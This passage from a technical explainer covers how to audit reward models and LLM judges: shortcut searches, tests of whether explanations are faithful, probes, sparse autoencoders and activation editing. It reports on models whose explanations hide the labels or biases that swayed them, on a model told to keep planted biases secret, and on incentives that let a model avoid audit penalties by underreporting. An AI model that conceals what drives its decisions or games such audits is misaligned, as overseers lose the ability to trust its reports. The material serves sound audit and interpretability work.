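Several of these shortcuts weren't independent discoveries, because the prompt that produced the explainer's first training examples already mentioned length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence. Training the reward model on examples that countered the shortcuts raised its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the shortcuts.

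Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search directly for answers with the wrong score, without using descriptions. To find good answers with low scores, they use a language model trained to give good answers, which writes one token at a time. At each step, they take the five most likely next tokens and favour the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward, while trying to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a language model trained to give bad answers and favour the highest reward instead.

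In one example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. A refusal with erratic capital letters and misspellings scored −1.21, while an answer that helped with the attack scored 2.08. The example shows that the reward model made a mistake, but it doesn't show why. The capitals, the misspellings or the refusal itself could have lowered the score, so an auditor would have to test each one separately.

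On two safety datasets, the method found more good answers with bad scores than a search that prompted a language model with a list of attributes. It was less thorough with bad answers. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became less readable.

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot propose |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scores for whole answers, an LLM judge and a list of topics | Features that neither the sampled answers nor later variations suggest |
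| Ravuru and Srivastava | Labelled data and the classifier's probabilities | Tone, topic, meaning and anything else that a line of code can't check |
| He and colleagues | Scores, several thousand answer pairs for training, and human preferences | Features that don't differ between the two answers shown |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Scores for unfinished answers, and language models that write good and bad ones | Any named feature, because it returns only examples |

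### What a search discards or never proposes

A search that relies on an LLM judge misses any shortcut that both the judge and the reward model favor. For example, the older LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did. With one of those judges, the search would have treated flattery as a feature that people like and discarded it. Wang and colleagues expect any capable judge to give similar results, and they publish example pairs so that readers can check. But the examples cover only features that the judge marked as undesirable, so they can't show which shortcuts it wrongly approved.

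The final test can also discard a shortcut when the judge has no preference about it. Ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the phrase failed the test because the judge was split exactly 50–50 between answers with and without it. The reward model is still relying on a shortcut, because the phrase has nothing to do with the quality of the code.

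Strict statistics discard other candidates. To avoid false alarms, the final test multiplied each p-value by 17, the number of candidates, and required a result below 0.01. Writing long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas raised the reward with all three rewriters, by 0.27, 0.99 and 6.37 points, and the judge rated it unfavorably. It failed because its corrected p-value for the reward was 0.088, but without the correction the value would have been about 0.005. One other rejected candidate, a section of notes in the documentation of Python code, would also have passed for both the reward model and the judge without it. An auditor could report such cases as unresolved and test them on more prompts.

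The number of shortcuts that the search never proposed is harder to estimate. Thirteen of the 20 topics yielded no candidates for the final test, which could mean that the reward model has no biases there or that the search failed to find them. Ecologists with a similar problem estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent samples. If one search found 10 shortcuts, another found 8, and 4 were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which the two searches together had found 14. The estimate would probably be too low, because two searches that use similar language models tend to find the same obvious shortcuts and miss the same strange ones.

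## Reading the scorer's own explanation

LLM judges and LLM hiring screens can give reasons for their decisions. Reading those reasons is the easiest audit because it requires no test cases or list of possible shortcuts. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) suggests that written reasons could make essay scoring more transparent. But a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with what determined the score.

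### How to test an explanation

An auditor can test explanations by adding a cue that shouldn't matter. Suppose a judge compares two answers to a question. The auditor labels answer 1 as new and answer 2 as old, and records the verdict and the reason. The auditor then swaps the labels and asks again. Two numbers summarise the results over many pairs:

- The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped.
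- The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention the label.

In practice, researchers often report the verdict shift as a difference:

shift = (share of pairs answer 1 wins when labelled new) − (share it wins when labelled old)

If answer 1 wins 72% of the time when labelled new and 42% when labelled old, the shift is 30 percentage points. The subtraction cancels any general preference for the answer that comes first. But, as with average gaps in the name tests, changes in opposite directions also cancel, so a 30-point shift could mean that 40 verdicts in 100 moved towards the new label and 10 moved away.

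The acknowledgement rate can only be interpreted alongside the shift. If the label decides 30 pairs in 100, a judge that mentions the label in exactly those pairs will have an acknowledgement rate of 30%, not 100%.

### Labels that judges follow but don't mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of forum explanations from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Some labels gave a date, either 2025 or 1950. Others gave a source: a human, an expert, a language model or unknown. The table shows the shift towards the first label in each row, in percentage points.

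| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

With only 100 pairs, shifts of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance, but a shift of 30 could not. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

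Some of the labels could be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to trust an expert. But a judge that used a label this way could have cited it in its explanation.

The prompt may have encouraged the judges to leave out what influenced their choices. It instructed them to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen response was better, but it had no instruction to report these influences. The required format also made the judges commit to a choice before writing their reasons.

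*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers, so the later paper probably reuses those results. The table shows the results for two kinds of label on the short stories.

| Judge | Shift towards new | Mentions date | Shift towards educated author | Mentions education |
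|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The judges also tended to favour stories labelled as written by an older author, but their explanations never mentioned the author's age. Gender labels had little effect, with shifts of at most 6 points in either direction, and no explanation mentioned them.

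Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open-weight models sometimes mention the labels, while closed models almost never do, although closed models are no less biased. This difference comes mostly from two of the three open-weight models. On the forum explanations, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, and both mentioned education even more often. Llama never mentioned the date, and it mentioned education in only 7% of its reasons, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for the closed models. With only three models in each group, it is hard to say whether openness explains any of the difference.

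The same model's explanations can also mention a label on one task and omit it on another. Gemma shifted towards new answers by 37 points on the forum explanations and 31 on the stories, but its mentions of the date fell from 46% on the forum explanations to zero on the stories. An auditor who had tested its explanations only on factual questions would have trusted them too much on stories.

### Swapped, meaningless and corrected labels

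Swapping labels shows that they affect verdicts, but not whether the judge is responding to what they say. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared five conditions using pairs of summaries:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 is labelled as a language model's work and summary 2 as that of older software.
- Flip: the same labels the other way round.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
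- Reveal-after: flipped labels first, then the original labels once the judge has given its verdict.

In most of the tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Without labels, the five judges, all small open-weight models, chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of cases. With the Truth labels, they chose it in 75% to 100%, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as the labels anchoring the verdicts. But with the flipped labels, the judges also chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of cases. If they had simply favoured language models, they would have switched to summary 2. Adding either set of labels seems to have pushed most of them towards summary 1.

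The reveal-after results are also ambiguous. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after seeing the corrected labels. One of them, Mistral-7B, had chosen summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, so its changes may have been a response to the correction itself rather than to the content of the labels.

The labels affected explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. In these cases, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's leaned towards the label, according to an automatic measure of wording. The figure was 10% or less for the other three judges.

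Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure that makes judges collect evidence before they choose. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the texts. It can't change these notes afterwards and must base its scores on them. Without labels, judges using this procedure called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, and the share was about the same with labels. Telling judges to consider the same four criteria without fixing their notes first worked much less well. Those judges still chose summary 1 in 66% to 92% of cases with the Truth labels.

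The procedure looks promising, but because it can declare ties, it also needs a test on pairs where one option is clearly better.

### Searching for biases that models don't mention

These tests all start with a cue the researchers chose. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combined the explanation test with an automated search. They applied the combined method to seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loan applications and university admissions.

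A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect decisions. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. The model under audit decides on both and explains its reasoning. A feature counts as an unmentioned bias if it meets two conditions:

1. Significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other.
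2. The model cites the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

The search found that five of the seven models favoured women in hiring without saying so, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had found larger gaps on the same résumés, and the models in their study also gave neutral-sounding reasons. The search also found features that earlier studies had not tested. One model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan decisions, three models favoured applicants with better English, and two favoured a formal tone.

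In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

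That 12.4% probably makes the model look less candid than it was. The gap of 3.7 points is a net change of about 92 decisions, but the published p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, in both directions. If the changes that cancelled out were random, religion caused only about 26% of the 350. A model that cited religion exactly when it mattered would do so in about 26% of cases, and the 30% rule would still classify the bias as unmentioned. Claude's rate was about half that, so it does seem to have left religion out of many of its reasons, though far fewer than the raw figure suggests.

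*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations, like its decisions, can change when it receives the same input twice. Tests of explanations therefore need reruns too.

To check how much their search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases by giving Gemma 3 27B instructions to favour certain applicants. In half of the 80 tests, they told it to keep the bias secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases. It missed the other six because the program that checks for mentions wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of bias. It also correctly left out all 40 biases that the model stated openly.

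### Explanations that help predict decisions

Explanations can be incomplete and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict a model's other decisions. They used real records about patients, employees, bank customers and others, along with a set of moral dilemmas. A model might, for example, predict whether an employee will leave the company and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar employee, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated:

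gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 available points, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge, since an outsider who understands the task could provide it. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

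About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

This test works best on records with a fixed list of features. With free text, an explanation can predict decisions well and still name the wrong feature. Suppose a judge model rewards length, but its explanation gives greater detail as the reason for its choice. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so the explanation would predict most of the model's verdicts, but its predictions would fail on an answer padded with repetition.

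### Rewarding accurate explanations

Training can make explanations more accurate if developers have some other evidence of what caused a decision. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used probes to get this evidence in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer. A probe estimated from the model's activations whether the hint had influenced the answer, and another language model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned that influence. When the hint had influenced the answer, the written reasoning of two of the models mentioned this in only 23% and 29% of cases.

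Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their reasoning match the probe's reading. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best training method raised scores from 0.57–0.60 to 0.69–0.73, with little loss of accuracy. Qwen3-8B's largest improvement came from no longer crediting hints that hadn't affected its answers. This makes its explanations more accurate, but it doesn't help an auditor worried about what they leave out. The researchers also didn't test judges or hiring screens, and the method needs a probe for each cue.

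Rewards can also teach a model to leave things out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a model that reports how much each part of an input influenced its decision, from 0 to 1. An auditor checks some of these reports by changing that part several times and counting how often the decision changes. The penalty is:

penalty = (reported influence − measured influence)²

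If changing a candidate's name alters the decision half of the time, the accurate report is 0.5. Three checks can't give a measured influence of exactly 0.5, so even an accurate report receives an average penalty of 0.083 when the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only the features that the model reports as important, the model can avoid the penalty by reporting 0 for every feature.

Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some checks for features chosen without regard to the report. In their simulation, a model that maximised its score reported 63% of features truthfully when the checks followed its report, and about 98% when 10% of the checks were independent of it. The share needed varies by case. If every feature changed the decision half the time, as the name does in the example, the auditor would have to reserve more than 25% of the checks for honest reporting to score higher than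 reporting nothing.

Real language models followed these incentives almost perfectly when researchers listed the payoff for each report, but much less when the models had to work out the payoffs themselves. The problem is therefore more likely to affect models trained on such penalties than current judges. An employer can already apply the solution by testing whether names and gender affect a hiring screen's scores, even when its explanations never mention them.

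### What a mention shows and what silence shows

A model can mention a feature that has little effect on its decisions. On the forum explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Gemma's verdicts by 0 points and Qwen's by 3. An auditor who took the mentions as evidence of reliance might have raised a false alarm, although verdict changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

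A model's explanation can also mention a feature only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions they described them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues' search counts a dismissal as a mention, so it would drop a feature that the model dismissed but still used. The search found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but the researchers say the underlying biases still exist.

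From Hong and colleagues' results, an auditor can estimate how much to change their mind when an explanation mentions a feature or leaves it out. The table shows how often the hint drove the answer before training, according to the probe.

| Model | All answers | Reasoning credits the hint | Reasoning doesn't credit the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 70% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 82% | 34% |
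| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 29% | 12% |

When any of the three models mentions the hint, the probability that the hint mattered roughly doubles, but when the model doesn't mention it, the probability falls by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Most of Qwen's mentions were still false alarms, so an auditor should follow up a mention by changing the feature and checking whether the decision changes. An auditor who assumed that an uncredited hint had no influence would have been wrong for about a third of the answers where Llama and Gemma didn't credit it.

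## Probing what the scorer encodes internally

A scorer's written reasons can leave out what determined the score, so an auditor may prefer to examine the network's internal state. The standard tool is a probe, which tests whether that state encodes a feature but not whether the score depends on it.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer then updates these lists, mixing in information from other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, each token has 4,096 activations at every layer. A reward model usually calculates its score from the activations of the last token, because by that point the network has processed the whole text.

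Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model encodes flattery:

1. Run the model on a few thousand answers and save the last token's activations at one layer.
2. Label each answer 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on answers that it didn't see in training.

The classifier in a linear probe is a weighted sum:

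P(feature present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ is the one from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training chooses w and b to minimise:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(correct label of text i) + α‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to study how language models represent grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For a feature that varies by degree, such as essay quality, auditors use linear regression instead of a classifier.

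Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained such regressions on six open-weight language models given essays from the ASAP collection. Each probe predicted human marks on a writing task that was missing from its training data. With Qwen3-8B, the probes reached an average kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best purpose-built scorer. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They trained a separate probe on each attention head and reported the head that did best on the test essays. Attention heads are small components, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them, so some will look good partly by luck.

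They also conclude that language models adapt their "evaluation perspectives" to different traits and essay types, because the probes' weights differed across traits and essay types. But the scores came from the probes, which were trained on human marks. The activations therefore contain enough information to predict those marks, but the result doesn't show that the models would use that information to grade.

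### Features that a probe can't find

Probes can also miss a feature that the scorer uses. Suppose a grader penalises essays whose length is far from 500 words. One activation holds the number of words minus 500, and a later layer turns its distance from zero into a penalty. A linear probe for "unusual length" will do badly on that activation, because very short and very long essays lie at opposite ends and no single cut-off separates both from the rest.

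Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an example of a linear probe missing information that a network uses. They trained a small network to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 like hours on a clock. The network's nonlinear output stage gave the right answer about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In some other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

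Saurez and colleagues prove that if a network extracts a feature through a linear step, a linear probe can find it there too. Language models contain many linear steps, which helps explain why linear probes work as often as they do. Many reward models also end with a weighted sum, but this guarantees only that a linear probe can recover the final score. The probe could still miss a feature that affects the score through earlier nonlinear steps.

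A nonlinear probe could find the unusual lengths, but a powerful probe may learn to compute a feature that the scorer never computes.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo couldn't have learned these invented tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined:

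selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

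*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal probe for the control task only memorises. Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

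A probe that beats one trained on random labels may still be detecting a correlated feature, so this comparison isn't enough for an audit. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects which word it is looking at. Similarly, a probe for essay quality could detect length and still easily beat a probe trained on random labels.

A better control targets the suspected confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and a probe that detected only position would do as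 well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

All 50 probes in the main results did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, measured in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. An auditor could apply this to essays by shuffling the quality labels among essays of about the same length.

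### Encoded but not used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the model encodes the feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode features that their task doesn't need. They kept only the MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a model decide whether one sentence followed from the other.

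Probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, the range was 80% to 83%. An auditor couldn't have told from these results whether tense was useful to a given model.

Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%, which was still above chance. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, probes could even detect a randomly inserted letter "c" that was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with smaller internal states encoded less of this irrelevant information.

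Most current scorers start from a pre-trained language model, so they inherit far more than word embeddings. To check for this, an auditor can run the same probe on the original language model. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the scorer is not evidence that the scorer learned the probed feature from marks or preferences.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. This is true only if the probe could have found the feature in the form the model uses. The modular arithmetic example shows that probes can't always do this.

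A successful probe of an essay grader built on BERT can mislead. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček note that probes can detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from BERT's activations for every word in the sentence. By changing those activations, they found that BERT uses this information only in the subject and the words that agree with it. The probing measures didn't distinguish these words from the others. Further training doesn't necessarily remove grammatical information. Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein trained models to answer questions and found that probes for grammar gave about the same results as before.

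Finding grammar and word order encoded in a BERT grader doesn't show that the grader uses them to score essays. The BERT scorer that Singla and colleagues tested hardly reacted to shuffled sentences. An auditor who concluded from probes that this scorer reads essays as connected text would be raising a false alarm about grammar. The conclusion would become false reassurance if the auditor took it to mean that the scorer doesn't rely on isolated words. Probes might well find the same grammar in the BERT grader from *Beyond Agreement*, which did react to word order within sentences, so they may not distinguish the two graders.

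More recently, *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models. In the study, 25 open-weight models with up to about 10 billion parameters marked 75 responses from a Taiwanese test of English for college students, and the researchers trained probes to predict the human marks. R² here is the share of the variation in human marks that a probe predicts at each model's best layer.

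| Task | Responses | Average length | Mean R² | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The models' own marks were much worse. Their correlation with the human marks across all 75 responses was typically 0.41, which means they explained about 17% of the variation. The probes' signal also usually weakened towards the last layer, where the model produces its mark. So the activations held information about quality that the marks didn't reflect. Shuffling the labels showed that the probes' success wasn't due to chance, but length could still explain part of it, since better responses to the same task are often longer.

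Huang and colleagues also looked for the marking scheme's separate criteria in the scorer's activations. A language model turned 26 good responses into 104 flawed versions, with worse grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and so on. For each criterion, they subtracted the average activations of the flawed versions from those of the originals. In the two longer tasks, the resulting directions differed partly between criteria.

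If the models used these directions separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the mark of an essay with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. But the matching direction raised marks by only 0.007 points more on average, less than 2% of its effect. These models were not trained to follow instructions or mark essays, so a commercial grader might behave differently. Human raters might also fail to separate the criteria, but the data contain only their overall marks.

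### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can test only features that the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder proposes features without labels, by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of ingredients:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first step turns the activations x into a much longer list z and sets all but the K largest entries to zero. The second step uses the remaining entries to build a copy of the activations, x̂. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many of them come to respond to something specific, such as web addresses. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and describe what those texts have in common.

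In 2024, an exploratory project tried this on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while "Thank you. No problem!" and admitting a mistake raised it. The researchers checked their descriptions of the features by writing new answers. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. Removing the matching features from the activations usually closed only part of the gap in reward, so other features must have contributed. Features that seemed to represent film titles and famous people failed the check.

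Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the method into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They cut off the upper half of a Llama 3 model, put the first step of a sparse autoencoder in its place, and calculated the reward as:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

The version based on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on Llama, so the design didn't seem to reduce accuracy. Starting from random numbers of the same size instead of the trained autoencoder lowered the score to 68.4.

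The formula shows exactly how much each active feature contributes to a reward, so an auditor doesn't need to test separately whether the score uses it. It is harder to know what the feature represents. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading extracts that activated each feature, and some of them fit poorly. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but its published extracts include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who trusts the label might conclude that the model rewards ethical answers when it partly rewards a polite closing line. Another feature, labelled "Derogatory and offensive", responds to advice about living frugally and using aliases. Features that rarely activate may have no description.

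Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere. But the formula guarantees that changing a weight affects only answers in which the feature is active, so the experiment shows which answers activate the feature but not what in them activates it. A feature that responded to stock refusal phrases could produce the same result, because a refusal is often the preferred answer to a dangerous request. To check the safety label, an auditor would have to edit the text, for instance by adding such a phrase to an unsafe answer and seeing whether the feature becomes active.

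Other projects connect features to descriptions in different ways. *SAFER* (2025) keeps the features rated most relevant to safety, which again depends on someone's interpretation of the texts. *SteerRM* (2026) looks for formatting features by comparing pairs of answers that differ in format. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition doesn't by itself determine which entry stands for which attribute. It trains one entry to follow natural differences in length, then uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to determine which direction means "longer". This is closer to a real check, although the rewrites can also change things other than length.

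Comparing good and bad texts without such edits can easily lead researchers to mislabel a feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looked for features of good reasoning by comparing 1,000 high-reward texts with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward texts were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may represent length or a finished solution instead of good reasoning.

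### Which parts of a probe matter

Sparse autoencoders can also help explain a successful probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. A probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They broke the activations down into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common.

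They then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| Largest effect of small changes | 5.4% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The fourth set accounts for both how strongly each feature is active and how closely it lines up with the probe. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model used. But an auditor who listed the features closest to the probe's weights would mostly have named the wrong ones. Weights can mislead in SARM too, because a feature with a large weight contributes little if it is only ever weakly active.

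A different type of probe gave unstable lists of top features. Its accuracy on the training data was always at least 98%, but only about 4 of its top 30 features under the strongest penalty on large weights were also in the top 30 without a penalty. All these results come from one model and one task.

### Probes trained on changes in behaviour

A probe for flattery learns from labels that describe the text, but an auditor can train a probe to detect use by labeling whether a feature changed the model's output. Hong and colleagues did this for the misleading hints in their study of written explanations. They ran each question with and without the hint and set the label to 1 if the hint raised the probability of the answer it suggested by more than a threshold. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations at the end of the hint, so that it could estimate the hint's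 influence without a second run.

The researchers made similar labels for multiplication. To calculate 23 × 45, a model might write the partial products 115 and 920 and add them to get 1,035. The researchers changed one of the partial products, say from 115 to 118. If the model then wrote 1,038, it was using the written partial products. If it still wrote 1,035, it had probably recalled the answer.

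Across the tasks and models, the probes were right on 83% to 91% of new examples. Accuracy alone can be misleading here. The probe estimated that hints influenced only 14% of Qwen3-8B's answers, so always predicting "no influence" would be right about 86% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score for detecting influence, which combines the share of real cases a probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The probes' F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, while always predicting "no influence" would score zero.

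The same approach could work for a grader. An auditor would add padding to a few thousand essays and label each one by whether its score rose by more than, say, half a point:

label = 1 if r(essay with padding) − r(essay) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A probe trained on the activations of the original essays could then predict which new essays would score higher if padded, without rewriting them. Errors in the edits would affect what the probe learns. For example, if the rewriter also corrected spelling, the probe would partly learn to find misspelt essays. It might also learn only that short essays gain more from padding. Comparing it with a probe trained on labels shuffled among essays of similar length would show whether it had learned anything else.

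## Editing the scorer's internal state

A probe can find a feature that the scorer never uses. To test whether the scorer uses it, an auditor can change the activations while the scorer runs and see whether the score changes. This is like swapping the name on a résumé, except that the text stays the same. The test requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can run it only on open-weight models.

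### Erasing a feature or setting it to a midpoint

The auditor first needs a direction that represents the feature. A common recipe is to run the model on many texts with the feature and many without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction u of length 1. For a text with activations h, the product u · h measures how much of the feature those activations contain. Erasure subtracts that amount:

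h′ = h − (u · h) u

Afterwards u · h′ is zero for every text, and everything at right angles to u is unchanged. If a reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of its final activations, r = w · h + c, then erasing u from those activations changes the score by:

r′ − r = −(u · h)(w · u)

If w · u is zero, the score doesn't change, no matter how accurately a probe can detect the feature. This is true of quality in the invented scorer that outputs 1 × length + 0 × quality.

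Zero can be a strange value for a model to receive. Suppose u is a gender direction, and u · h averages 8 for résumés with men's names and 12 for those with women's names. Erasure sets both to 0, far from anything the later layers normally handle. Affine editing sets both to the midpoint m, which is 10:

h′ = h − (u · h − m) u

Both edits remove the difference between the groups along u, but affine editing leaves the activations closer to their usual values.

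### Copying activations between inputs

Activation patching doesn't need a direction. It needs two inputs that differ in the feature, such as an essay with its spelling corrected and the same essay with mistakes:

1. Run the model on the corrected essay and save its activations.
2. Run it on the misspelt essay and record the score.
3. Run it on the misspelt essay again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
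4. Measure how far the score moves towards that of the corrected essay.

restored share = [r(patched) − r(misspelt)] / [r(corrected) − r(misspelt)]

If the corrected essay scores 4, the misspelt one 3 and the patched run 3.6, the component restores 60% of the difference.

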